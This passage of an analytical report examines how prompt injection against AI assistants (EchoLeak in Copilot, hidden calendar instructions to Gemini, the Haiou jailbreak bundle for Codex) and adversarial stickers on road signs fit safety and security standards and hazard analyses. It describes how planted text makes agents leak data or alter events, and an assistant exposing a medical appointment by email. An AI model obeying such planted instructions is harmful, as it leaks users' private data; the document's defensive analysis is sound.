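In February 2024 a researcher found that an email could make Microsoft's Copilot collect private data from an inbox and put it into a link, which the user had to click for the data to leak. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). By January 2025 Aim Security had a working attack on Copilot, EchoLeak, that needed no click. Microsoft's repairs each blocked a way for data to leave, but Copilot's model could still mistake a stranger's text for an instruction. Amazon dealt with a similar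 leak in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links, which also left the model unchanged.

Such repairs are worth making. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews publicised attacks on machine-learning systems and argues that existing measures outside the model could have reduced the risk in many of them. Blocking a link works however persuasive the next email is. But the defender has to find every exit, because an attacker can use any that was missed.

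Sprint also protected most Jeep owners by changing the surrounding system, blocking the route before they had installed FCA US's update. The update corrected the specific mistake, and NHTSA judged that the remedies appeared to have eliminated the flaws that could let a remote intruder affect vehicle control. A detector that mistakes a poster for a sign can't be fixed this way, because no single line of code causes the error. A carmaker has to retrain the detector, add a check such as GhostBusters, or wait for the next generation of hardware.

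Repairs can reach users faster in the environmental cases. Microsoft's repair reached every customer without any action on their part, whereas the Jeep update took about two years to reach nearly everyone. However, Jeep owners could find out whether their car was at risk, because FCA US listed every affected model. Wang's team told the manufacturers about the stop-sign attacks but agreed not to say which car was vulnerable, so that car's owners can't take precautions.

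### Where the two routes meet

A manipulated document can give an outsider some of the powers of an intruder. In EchoLeak, the attacker had no password, but Copilot read the employee's files on the attacker's behalf, acting as what the NCSC's article calls a "confused deputy". Kim and colleagues cite an incident in which attackers used prompt injection to reach private repositories on GitHub.

An intruder can also falsify the environment from inside the system. Curran and colleagues describe an experiment on Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving software, in which code inserted into the system altered sensor data as it arrived, making the vehicle brake hard or crash. Replaying recorded scenes was also enough to cause serious accidents. The false data deceived the planning software much as a phantom would, but the usual remedy of comparing sensors did not stop the attack. It worked even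 when the software combined lidar with cameras, because an intruder can alter the data before the software compares it.

An attacker can also use one route to prepare for the other. Keen Security Lab studied a Tesla's software from inside before misleading the car with stickers. Kim and colleagues classify attackers by their access during the attack, which is sensible for describing what a victim faces but leaves out this preparation. Makers who prevent outsiders from studying their software may also make environmental attacks harder to design.

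Plain text can even be used to compromise a system. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes Haiou, a jailbreak bundle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. It persistently changes the agent's trusted instructions so that the agent advertises a third-party AI service. Check Point Research, which discovered the bundle, calls it "prompt adware". Haiou needs no conventional malicious program, but it falls outside environmental manipulation because it alters the trusted instructions themselves. It is less clear whether the access was unauthorised if users willingly installed the jailbreak without knowing about the advertising.

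### Which differences matter for safety

The access an attacker needs determines which protections apply. Passwords and closed ports keep intruders out of a car's systems, but they don't stop a poster beside the road from misleading the car. Good judgment about its surroundings doesn't protect an agent from someone who can send commands directly to its brakes. Makers need both kinds of protection, because a system that is strong in one may be weak in the other.

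Worn paint, a billboard or an unintentionally misleading document can also cause several of the errors in the table, so fixing them makes the agent safer even if nobody ever attacks it. An intruder's command to disable the brakes has no accidental equivalent. This is a reason to take the sign and lane cases seriously, even though no attacks are known and the cases may seem contrived.

The harm from an attack depends much more on what the agent can do than on the route the attacker takes. An assistant that can send money may lose it to a thief who uses a stolen password or a forged web page. Hatami and colleagues recommend estimating each threat's likelihood and impact, how hard it is to detect and what the defence costs. These estimates apply equally well to break-ins and to attacks through the environment, such as a misleading sticker.

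Other distinctions are mostly labels. Curran and colleagues call an altered road an "indirect" attack on perception and a laser aimed at a sensor a "direct" one, but neither requires access to the car's computer. FCA US recalled 1.4 million vehicles even though it denied that the flaw was a defect. Mobileye refused to call phantoms a flaw, but its camera still registered them as real. The label matters in practice mainly when it decides which engineers are responsible for the problem and which standard applies.

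## Which safety and security rules cover a deliberate trigger

Three international standards cover different things that can go wrong with a car's electronics. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed camera chip or a software bug. ISO 21448, which engineers call the SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality") standard, covers functional insufficiencies. ISO/SAE 21434, which ISO developed with the engineering society SAE, covers cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. Which standard applies to a missed stop sign depends on why the car missed it.

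| Why the car misses the stop sign | Standard that applies |
|---|---|
| The camera's hardware fails | ISO 26262 |
| Low sun blinds a working camera | ISO 21448 |
| An intruder changes the car's software | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| A stranger puts a sticker on the sign | Open to dispute |

### Faults and insufficiencies

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that the standard implicitly assumes a system will be safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. That assumption fails when a detector works as built but mistakes a picture on a billboard for a stop sign, so ISO added a second standard to cover such cases.

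ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can lead to very different assessments of the same feature. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analysed a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The hazard was that the system might switch on where it shouldn't. Under ISO 26262, this hazard received the lowest rating, which calls for ordinary quality management and no special safety measures, because the driver remains responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, the same hazard could cause severe injuries and needed further assessment. Tesla's reply to the lane stickers, that a driver can always override Autopilot, resembles the reasoning behind the lower rating.

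Some problems fall under both standards even when nobody intends harm. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts sensor problems by root cause, giving the example of a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside. The crack is a hardware fault, and the moisture comes from the environment. Sorting by root cause is even harder when a sticker on a sign causes a detector to make an error, because the root cause could be the detector's sensitivity to odd patterns or the person who exploited it.

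### Two exclusions in the SOTIF standard

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 does not apply to "cybersecurity threats" or to *feature abuse*, ISO's term for "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use". It does cover misuse that makers could reasonably foresee, so they have to consider drivers who stop paying attention.

"Feature abuse" is a poor description of a stranger using tape to mislead a car. The phrase "intended use" suggests a user, such as a driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel so that the car detects a hand, and the stranger isn't using the car. The wording doesn't say whose deliberate actions count, so a lawyer could argue that it covers the stranger. But under that reading, a teenager who turned a road sign round as a joke would also be abusing a feature of every car that passed.

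In the 2019 edition, ISO defined feature abuse more narrowly, as "intentional alteration to the system operation". That definition doesn't cover tape on a sign, because the tape alters only the sign.

"Cybersecurity threats" is a better fit, but the scope statement doesn't define what the phrase covers. The 2019 edition was more helpful because it included a table matching causes of harm to standards. The table assigned attacks that exploit "vehicle security vulnerabilities" to the cybersecurity standard, then in draft. Effects of the car's surroundings, including other road users and "passive" infrastructure, fell under ISO 21448 and ISO 26262.

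A road sign is passive infrastructure, so under the 2019 table a taped sign is a matter for security engineers only if it exploits a security vulnerability in the car. Mobileye reportedly said that projected signs exploited no vulnerability. If so, they count as part of the car's surroundings, and safety engineers should deal with them. A manufacturer that denies a projected sign is a security problem can't consistently exclude it from the safety analysis on the grounds that it is a security threat.

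*Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by Dede, Hamon and colleagues for the EU's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's research centre, takes the opposite view. It treats stickers on stop signs and paint on roads as cybersecurity attacks, while noting that they may require no access to the car's internal systems. On that view, the 2022 exclusion does apply to the stranger. This seems the more natural reading of the current text, since the stranger is deliberately trying to make the car fail.

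### The gap between safety and security

If safety engineers may leave attackers out of their analysis, the security standard has to cover them. Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2021) argued in *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* that it didn't. The safety standard, ISO 21448, dealt with the limits of sensors but left out security. The security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, didn't deal with specific threats such as attacks on sensors. They concluded that nobody had yet addressed the safety of autonomous systems under sensor attack, and proposed a way to simulate such attacks.

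The omission in ISO 21448 is more serious because that standard excludes attackers, whereas ISO/SAE 21434 sets out a process for finding and managing threats without listing particular ones. A manufacturer can therefore include stickers among the threats it considers. Researchers have applied the standard's threat analysis to attacks on traffic signs, and Nassi's team adapted it for attacks through calendar invitations. The process can handle environmental manipulation, but a security team that thinks only of intruders could complete it without considering road signs.

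*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) compares nine standards and other rules that bear on AI in cars. The researchers concluded that these do not fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks, and that neither a safety analysis nor a security analysis is enough alone. Their worked example includes adversarial inputs in both analyses.

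### Newer standards for AI in cars

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, it directly addresses poor robustness (a model's tendency to fail when its input changes slightly) and recommends redundancy and robustness testing. Both measures could help against an adversarial patch, even if the manufacturer adopts them for another reason.

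ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and leaves hazard analysis to them and to other vehicle-level standards. An engineer deciding whether to count an attacker as a source of harm must therefore return to the standard that excludes cybersecurity threats. The table of related publications in the 2024 document's introduction lists no cybersecurity standard either. The trade publication Automotive IQ's *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems* describes the specification as emphasising strong cybersecurity measures. That may be true of its design advice, but it doesn't determine who has to analyse the threat.

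UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, comes closer to covering a deliberate trigger. Pavlitska and colleagues report that it names adversarial vulnerabilities among the problems of neural networks. The standard centres on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe for a given use in a given environment. Koopman and Widen also note that, unlike the ISO standards, UL 4600 counts property damage as well as injuries and assesses the vehicle's total risk instead of each hazard separately.

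A safety case that ignored stickers would have an obvious gap for a reviewer to find. But the maker writes the safety case and has leeway to define "safe" in it, so a lot depends on the reviewer.

### UN rules for vehicles

In countries that apply it, UN Regulation 155 legally requires makers to run a cybersecurity management system that covers a vehicle's whole life. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, says these requirements map closely to those of ISO/SAE 21434. The regulation therefore probably shares the standard's weakness, which is that a sound process can still start from an incomplete list of threats.

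In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to maintain audited safety management systems and monitor their vehicles' performance after release. One version of the rules is a global technical regulation that countries can write into their own law, and the other, Regulation No. 185, lets countries recognise one another's approvals.

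Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Under a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, member countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected it to take effect in about a month.

The new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A maker's safety case could therefore cover attacks on signs, but the rules don't centre on standard tests that would expose a weakness the maker overlooked.

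The requirement that an automated car drive at least as well as a competent human driver may matter more, because it applies regardless of who caused the difficulty. A competent driver doesn't stop in the middle of a road for a stop sign in an advertisement, so a car that does falls short, whether a hacker or an advertising agency put the sign there. A car would also fall short if it missed a sign because of stickers that look like graffiti to people. Mobileye's argument that a speed limit sign altered with tape could fool people too would carry some weight under this requirement.

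*The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by the security company AUTOCRYPT, summarises the aim as preventing injuries that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. After nearly a decade of published demonstrations, a maker would struggle to call an altered sign unforeseeable. But nobody has tested that argument, and an approval authority might still treat the question as one for the cybersecurity rules.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft guidance on which cybersecurity problems vehicle makers should report. An earlier wording covered the compromise of a safety-relevant electronic control unit, a small computer that helps run a car. The proposal widens this to any cybersecurity threat to such a unit and aligns reporting with Regulation 155. A sticker would not have been reportable under the earlier wording, because it doesn't compromise a computer. It might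 be reportable under the new one, but only if engineers accept that something can threaten a control unit while leaving it intact.

China has its own mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. At a January meeting, China's representative said the national rules are based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

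### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem more directly than the vehicle standards do. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts to exploit their weaknesses. It also lists attacks that developers must guard against where appropriate, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". An adversarial patch fits that description whether or not the attacker broke into anything.

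Yet Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security research, says that the Act treats many components of automated driving as high-risk systems. But the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts motor vehicles from most of its requirements, including Article 15. The European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles, so carmakers may later face the same duty through those rules.

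Lawmakers have postponed the duty for systems that Article 15 does cover. It was due to begin on 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July, less than a week before that deadline. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026), the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products.

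The stand-alone group includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review, 2026). The recruiter's assistant that a candidate tricks with a hidden line in a CV should fall into this group. From December 2027, its developer will have to guard against such hidden instructions and run a risk management process, the Act's closest equivalent to a hazard analysis. An assistant that summarises email and manages a calendar usually isn't high-risk, so Article 15 would probably not have covered EchoLeak or the invitations that opened the shutters in Tel Aviv.

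### Guidance for software agents

Developers of ordinary software agents have no counterpart to ISO 21448. They have catalogues of attacks instead:

- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition covers both altered inputs that a model misreads and indirect prompt injection.
- OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, put prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models.
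- MITRE, a US research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems.

All of these are voluntary, and none requires a hazard analysis. They help a developer recognise that a stranger's email may contain instructions. They leave the developer to work out what harm would follow in a particular product, for instance if the assistant that reads the email can also open the windows.

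Still, nobody disputes that security teams are responsible for planted emails. Microsoft and Google both gave the problem to their security teams and fixed their products, though no rule assigned it to them. The car industry does much more formal hazard analysis, but there is less agreement about whether that analysis should cover deliberate triggers. Under these standards, robots and drones have neither the formal analysis nor the clear responsibility, because ISO 21448 covers only road vehicles in series production, and the published attacks on robots and drones involved research systems with no customers to protect.

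### Is the division sensible?

Safety and security engineers need different tools. Driving records help a safety engineer deal with glare but not with an attacker, whereas a security engineer already knows how to assess what an attacker can reach and how much effort it would take. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says ISO kept ISO 21448 separate from ISO 26262 for a similar reason, since insufficiencies and faults call for different measures. A single standard might well do each job worse, and a maker can apply all three.

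The separation causes problems even between the two safety standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* points to the extra work of keeping both sets of documents consistent, and to issues such as sensor noise that engineers can't easily handle within ISO 26262. When a security team is added, safety engineers may pass a sticker on to it as a cybersecurity threat, and the security team may pass it back because nobody broke into the system. Mobileye's and Tesla's replies to researchers are consistent with this failure but don't prove it, since neither company has published its internal analyses.

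Regulators may not catch problems that no team handles. Koopman and Widen write that NHTSA's recalls and investigations typically involve a failure to meet federal vehicle safety standards, which mainly cover conventional safety features and not automated driving. Less often, NHTSA acts on a pattern of incidents, but an attack that nobody has carried out yet leaves no such pattern. However, the Jeep recall shows that NHTSA can act before a real attack.

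The gap between the safety and security rules depends on whether the same trigger could occur by chance. ISO 21448 covers the weakness that McAfee's strip of tape exposed, however the maker learned of it, because ordinary vandalism could expose it too. It also covers pictures of signs on billboards and stray marks on a road, which can occur without an attacker. The standard leaves the attacker out of its analysis, but the maker must still deal with the weakness. Weather and wear will almost never produce a finely tuned adversarial patch, so only the security analysis is likely to consider one.

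The gap is therefore narrower than Shimizu and colleagues suggested, but it remains. A maker could follow ISO 21448 carefully, conclude from driving records that badly altered digits are too rare to matter, and never consider how often they would appear if someone altered them on purpose.

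## How a hazard analysis can account for an attacker who chooses the trigger

A carmaker can't remove every weakness from a car, so its engineers rank them. A weakness with a very rare trigger usually ranks low, but that ranking is right only while the trigger stays rare, and an attacker who knows about the weakness can trigger it at will.

### Exposure and attack feasibility

Under ISO 26262, safety engineers carry out a *hazard analysis and risk assessment* (HARA). They score each hazard for severity, for controllability (whether the driver or anyone else could still prevent the harm) and for *exposure* (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard can arise). They combine the scores into a level from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development work. A failure that could kill people and that hardly anyone could control gets a D if the situation is common, but only an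 A if the situation is extremely rare.

Exposure refers to how often a driving situation occurs, such as approaching a junction. Engineers who apply ISO 21448 also ask how often triggering conditions occur, such as low sun shining into the camera. Driving records can help answer both questions if future traffic resembles past traffic.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, explain why this assumption fails against an attacker. They describe attack and defence as a game in which it matters who moves first. If the attacker must commit to a method before seeing the defender's model, the method produces a fixed range of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. If the defender moves first, as a carmaker does whenever it sells a car, the attacker can fit each input to the finished model, and there is no fixed range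 to sample.

In the *threat analysis and risk assessment* (TARA) of ISO/SAE 21434, security engineers rate the harm an attack would do and its *attack feasibility*, which is how easily someone could carry it out given the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment required. When Nassi and colleagues adapted this method to Google's assistants, an attack that relied only on public information scored 3 for knowledge, one that needed the user's password scored 1, and one that needed details of the assistant's implementation scored 0.

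A taped speed-limit sign has low exposure and high feasibility, so the two methods can produce opposite ratings for it. Neither rating predicts how often such attacks will happen. Almost anyone could tape a sign, but there are no publicly known cases of anyone doing so to harm a car's occupants, and a feasibility rating doesn't account for how many people would want to.

The gap can widen when a system has several weaknesses. Suppose trigger number i is present in a share fᵢ of the situations an agent meets, and misleads the agent with probability pᵢ when it is. If no two triggers coincide, then

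P(error by chance) = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

P(error under attack) = the largest of p₁, p₂, p₃, …

The second line assumes an attacker who knows the best trigger and can supply it. In the 30 tests of sign attacks on four production cars, the average success rate was 6.67% and the highest was 100%. A very rare trigger adds almost nothing to the first line even if it works every time, so an analysis based on averages can overlook the trigger an attacker would pick.

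*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a case study in healthcare, rates each risk by its most plausible attack path. For example, an injected instruction that directly changes a treatment suggestion is more likely to succeed than an attack that must take over several parts of the system in turn, so the paper bases the rating on the direct path.

### The same weakness by chance and on purpose

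The web survey by Khodayari and colleagues makes it possible to put rough numbers on the difference. They found planted instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages. An agent that read 1,000 of those pages a day, picked at random, would on average meet

1,000 × 9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 0.008

affected pages a day. Suppose it followed the instructions 8% of the time, the highest rate the team measured for any group of models. That would make about 0.0006 events a day, or one every four years or so. The agent's owner might accept that. A company running a million such agents would have about 645 events a day.

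If an attacker puts an affected page in front of the agent, the chance is 8% per attempt. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%

The model is equally weak in both cases. By getting the page read, the attacker has multiplied the risk per page by about 124,000.

Lower rates of following instructions reduce both results:

| Share of instructions followed | Events a day by chance, across a million agents | Chance of success in ten attempts on one agent |
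|---|---|---|
| 8% (small models, plain text) | 645 | 57% |
| 2.4% (most resistant group, plain text) | 194 | 22% |
| 0.6% (closed-source models, all formats) | 48 | 6% |

The figure of 645 overstates the harm, because most of the instructions were harmless to the agent's user or aimed at scrapers. Instructions to run commands or reveal secrets appeared on at most 151 pages, some of them outside the 1.2 billion. Counting only those pages would reduce the figure to about ten. The 8% also comes from a test of page summaries, not of actions such as payments. Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, as Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 showed.

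Other limits of the survey could make it understate the risk. Khodayari and colleagues regard their count as a lower bound. The affected pages also belonged to only 285 hosts, so an agent whose work took it to one of those hosts could meet planted instructions every day, while most other agents would never meet any. But even if the survey had missed 99 of every 100 affected pages, an attacker who could choose the page would still raise the risk more than a thousandfold.

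### Rating five weaknesses twice

A maker can run both a hazard analysis (HARA) and a threat analysis (TARA) on the same system. Pavlitska and colleagues did this for the camera software of a car that drives itself at least some of the time. For each of five known weaknesses of neural networks, they used the HARA to assess how it could cause harm and the TARA to assess what an attacker could do with it.

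| Weakness | Hazard in the HARA | Example of a threat in the TARA | Highest security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor performance in unfamiliar scenes | The car misses an object and hits it | Someone puts an unfamiliar object in front of the car | High |
| Heavy demand for computing power | The car brakes or steers too late | Someone changes the scene rapidly to slow the software down | Medium |
| Decisions that engineers can't explain | Faults stay hidden | Someone causes errors that nobody can trace | Medium |
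| Physically implausible outputs | A false obstacle causes a wrong manoeuvre | Someone adds an object with an unrealistic shape | Medium |
| Sensitivity to small changes | Crafted inputs cause a crash or a missed detection | A sticker makes a vehicle look like empty road | High |

Pavlitska and colleagues considered the safety impact of implausible outputs relatively low, but saw a higher security risk because an attacker could use them to mislead the car without setting off its usual safety responses.

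The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, as they acknowledge, and aren't based on incident data or a panel of experts. One rating shows how easily the likelihood of an accident gets confused with the feasibility of an attack. The researchers gave attacks with unfamiliar objects only medium feasibility because such inputs are rare. Rarity makes an accident less likely, but it doesn't hinder an attacker who brings the object along. They also rated the sticker attack medium, because the attacker has to get physically close. Judging by the evidence from production cars, finding a sticker that works is probably harder.

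Scoring threats on established security scales still involves subjective choices. Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database, for example, disagreed about how severe EchoLeak was. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, scored each threat on two such scales and acknowledges that its own scoring involved such choices.

### Starting from the loss

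Analysts using *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) postpone the question of likelihood. They first list the losses they won't accept, such as a death or a leak of patient records. They then draw a diagram of what controls what and what information each controller receives. From the diagram they work out the *unsafe control actions*, which come in four kinds. With automatic emergency braking, for example, the car might fail to brake for a pedestrian, brake for nothing, brake too late or release the brakes too soon. Finally, they ask what could cause each one.

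Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, extended STPA to attacks as STPA-Sec. They wanted security teams to concentrate less on threats and more on how a system gets into a state that a threat can exploit. The early steps are the same as in STPA, but in the last step analysts consider deliberate causes as well as accidental ones. This suits environmental manipulation well, because a controller acts on its model of the world, and either kind of cause can make that model wrong. A self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian won't brake for them, whether the cause is fog or a shirt patterned to fool the detector.

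Shimizu and colleagues did such an analysis for emergency braking. They began with five safety constraints, one of which required the car to brake within a set time once the nearest object ahead came within a set distance. They identified 21 unsafe control actions that could break the constraints, and 15 hazard scenarios that could lead to those actions. They then collected published attacks on radar, cameras and lidar, sorted them into 11 types by effect, and matched them to the causes in the hazard scenarios. This produced 102 attack scenarios. In one, an adversarial patch stops the camera from detecting a pedestrian, so the car doesn't brake.

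The scenarios specify what to test but not details such as where the attacker stands. The team chose those details only when they placed a scenario in a simulated street. In their demonstration, an attacker jammed the car's radar while a pedestrian stepped out from behind parked vehicles. The car detected the pedestrian too late when it used radar alone, but stopped in time when it also used a camera. The number of detections the tracking software required before accepting an object also mattered, much as the memory for signs did in production cars. Requiring two in a row led to fewer crashes than requiring nine out of twelve, but the car sometimes braked too soon.

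Analysts using STPA still have to decide which losses count and how much detail the diagram needs, and a maker can't tell from 102 scenarios without probabilities where to spend its money. Shimizu's list also depends on published attacks, so it can't include a kind that nobody has described yet.

*Modelling Safety of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs) under Cyber-Attacks* (Kosari, Popov and Roy, 2023) presents a probabilistic model in which hazards appear on the road at random and the car detects them immediately, late or not at all. A successful attack makes the car's perception or its safety monitor less reliable. The model can compare the damage from different kinds of attack, but its users have to supply the rate of attacks and their chance of success, and nobody has those numbers. Attacks also arrive at random in the model, so it leaves out an attacker who waits for a pedestrian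 to step into the road.

### If the attacker simply removes the sign

Gilmer and colleagues doubted that the stop-sign stickers posed much of a security problem. Making them takes effort and expertise, and they may not work on a real car. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which always works and requires no knowledge of machine learning. The wind also knocks signs down, and some junctions that should have a sign lack one, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues therefore questioned whether a detector that resists small alterations but reads ordinary signs less well would be an improvement.

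This is a good objection to treating stickers as a special problem, but it supports a broader hazard analysis. The analysis can cover the effect, a car failing to register a stop sign, whatever the cause. A stored map or a check for crossing traffic helps whether the sign has blown down, been stolen or had a sticker put on it. *SAFE and Secure* describes a hazard analysis method, SAFE, in which analysts consider an error's immediate effect on a component separately from its cause, so one set of categories covers both faults and attacks. The same approach works for false signs.

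The cause still affects how long the danger lasts. Drivers notice a missing stop sign, and somebody eventually replaces it, but a sticker that passes for graffiti and misleads only one model of car could stay up for months. Gilmer and colleagues don't think an attacker would insist on a less noticeable change, but they accept that an attacker may gain from one, because it is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone detects it.

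### Whose job the analysis is

Some engineers would leave attackers to the security team, following the division of labour that *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes. The best argument for this is that security engineers already know how to judge an attacker's skill and access. This division has also worked for Microsoft's and Google's office assistants.

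In *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements*, Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2017) criticize security teams for defending against particular threats, often too late, and neglecting the setting in which the system has to work. They regard the security of systems that control physical equipment as "first and foremost a safety problem". For example, a security engineer may know that a sticker can hide a road sign from a self-driving car without knowing what the car does at a junction when it misses the sign.

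The opposite choice is to treat an attack as one more triggering condition. Engineers can then deal with a strange mark on a sign without first settling whether it is vandalism or an attack. They can also use existing tools. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German study that applies STPA to an autonomous vehicle, notes that ISO 21448 names STPA as a way to find triggering conditions. Adding deliberate causes would make the same analysis close to STPA-Sec. Engineers would first have to widen their lists of conditions, since those that *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes are mainly weather, lighting, road conditions, driver behaviour and the system's own constraints.

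Fog may blind a camera, but an attacker can also tamper with the backup. If two safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, independently and by chance, both fail together one time in 10,000, but that figure doesn't apply when an attacker can defeat both on purpose. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) lists threats to the independence of safety barriers among the issues that a safety case has to address.

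Bloomfield and colleagues favour a joint analysis. They tried one on a self-driving golf cart intended as a taxi on private land, using a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, a team goes through the connections between components with a list of guidewords, such as "interruption", and asks what each deviation could cause. They included malicious acts among the possible causes of these deviations. They assumed a sophisticated attacker with expert knowledge, because once the vehicle is on sale, anyone can buy one and practise on it. Through the study, they identified extra alarms and monitoring for the machine-learning components.

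A joint analysis is the best way to catch decisions that help one side and hurt the other, like the tracking setting in Shimizu's simulation. But it's expensive because it needs both kinds of expert throughout, and they still have no common unit for frequency and feasibility. Bloomfield's and Pavlitska's studies show that it can be done, but neither compares its results with what separate teams would have found.

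Safety and security engineers may need to share only part of the analysis. They could agree on one list of losses and hazardous actions, then rate the causes separately. Safety engineers would estimate how often a trigger occurs by chance, and security engineers would judge how easily someone could create one deliberately. The worse of the two ratings would determine how much protection the agent needs. A weakness that anyone can trigger with tape would then need protection even if its exposure rating were low.

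### When a demonstration makes a trigger known

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the maker knows about them and whether they are hazardous. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the goal is to leave as few unknown hazardous scenarios as possible. A published attack helps answer both whether a scenario is known and whether it is hazardous, but not equally well.

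Once researchers have shown that a sticker can hide a stop sign from a car on sale, other carmakers can hardly describe the scenario as unknown. It may not be hazardous for their own cars, since most attempts to hide signs from production cars have failed. It therefore seems reasonable to require carmakers to test their cars after such a result is published, unless they already have the result from a report about their own product, and to require changes only if the result shows they are needed.

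No company can test every attack in the literature. Grouping attacks by effect reduces the number of tests, because one test of how the car behaves after missing a sign covers many ways of hiding the sign. Attacks that have worked on a commercial product and take little skill should come first, so black tape should be tested before a pattern that has only fooled a laboratory classifier.

A reassuring result also goes out of date. Exposure to low sun changes little from year to year, but the feasibility of an attack can change in a day, when someone publishes a method or sells a tool. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the threats to a vehicle to change after it goes on sale and its protections to weaken, which may shorten the useful life of its equipment. On the web, Khodayari and colleagues found that most planted instructions were fixed text, and they warn against treating the low success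 rates as a long-term ceiling.

Changes to the agent matter as much as changes in the threat. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to advanced AI models. One hazard it identifies is that safeguards may no longer match what a model can do. It recommends detecting the mismatch and then either strengthening the safeguards or restricting the model to what they can cover. By the same rule, a company should redo the analysis before giving its office assistant access to payments, even if the model and the known attacks have not changed.

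Teams increasingly use language models to help write these analyses, which creates another agent to protect. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and finds that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of the system. It also identifies hazards that need no attacker, such as emailing a report that still has unresolved errors. The study derives 29 principles from the hazards and links each to a specific check in the tool's code.

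### An office assistant, step by step

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong et al., 2026) applies STPA to an assistant that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The assistant can list and change events and send emails. The paper's example involves no attacker. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting, and the assistant moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to colleagues.

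The table follows that leak and a second loss through the analysis. The deliberate triggers are the calendar invitations that researchers used against Gemini.

| Step | Private details leak | Colleagues miss a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Colleagues or strangers learn about a medical appointment | People turn up at the wrong time |
| Hazardous action | The assistant puts details of one event in an email to people outside it | The assistant changes an event without telling everyone invited |
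| Weakness | The model may not recognise sensitive details, and may obey text it reads | The model may skip a step, and may obey text it reads |
| Accidental trigger | A private appointment clashes with a meeting | Two meetings clash, and the model overlooks someone |
| Deliberate trigger | An invitation with hidden instructions to send out details | An invitation with hidden instructions to change or delete events |
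| Safeguard | Software blocks any email containing details that are private to its recipient | Software requires an email to every attendee after each change |

Each safeguard applies to both the accident and the attack, despite their different triggers, because it acts on what the assistant does. Doshi and colleagues want separate software to check every action before it happens, so that the assistant can't bypass the rules. The software would block some actions, require others, allow safe ones without asking, and refer doubtful cases to the user. Asking only about doubtful cases should reduce the number of requests that people approve without reading.

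A simple product shows why this last line of defence matters so much against an attacker:

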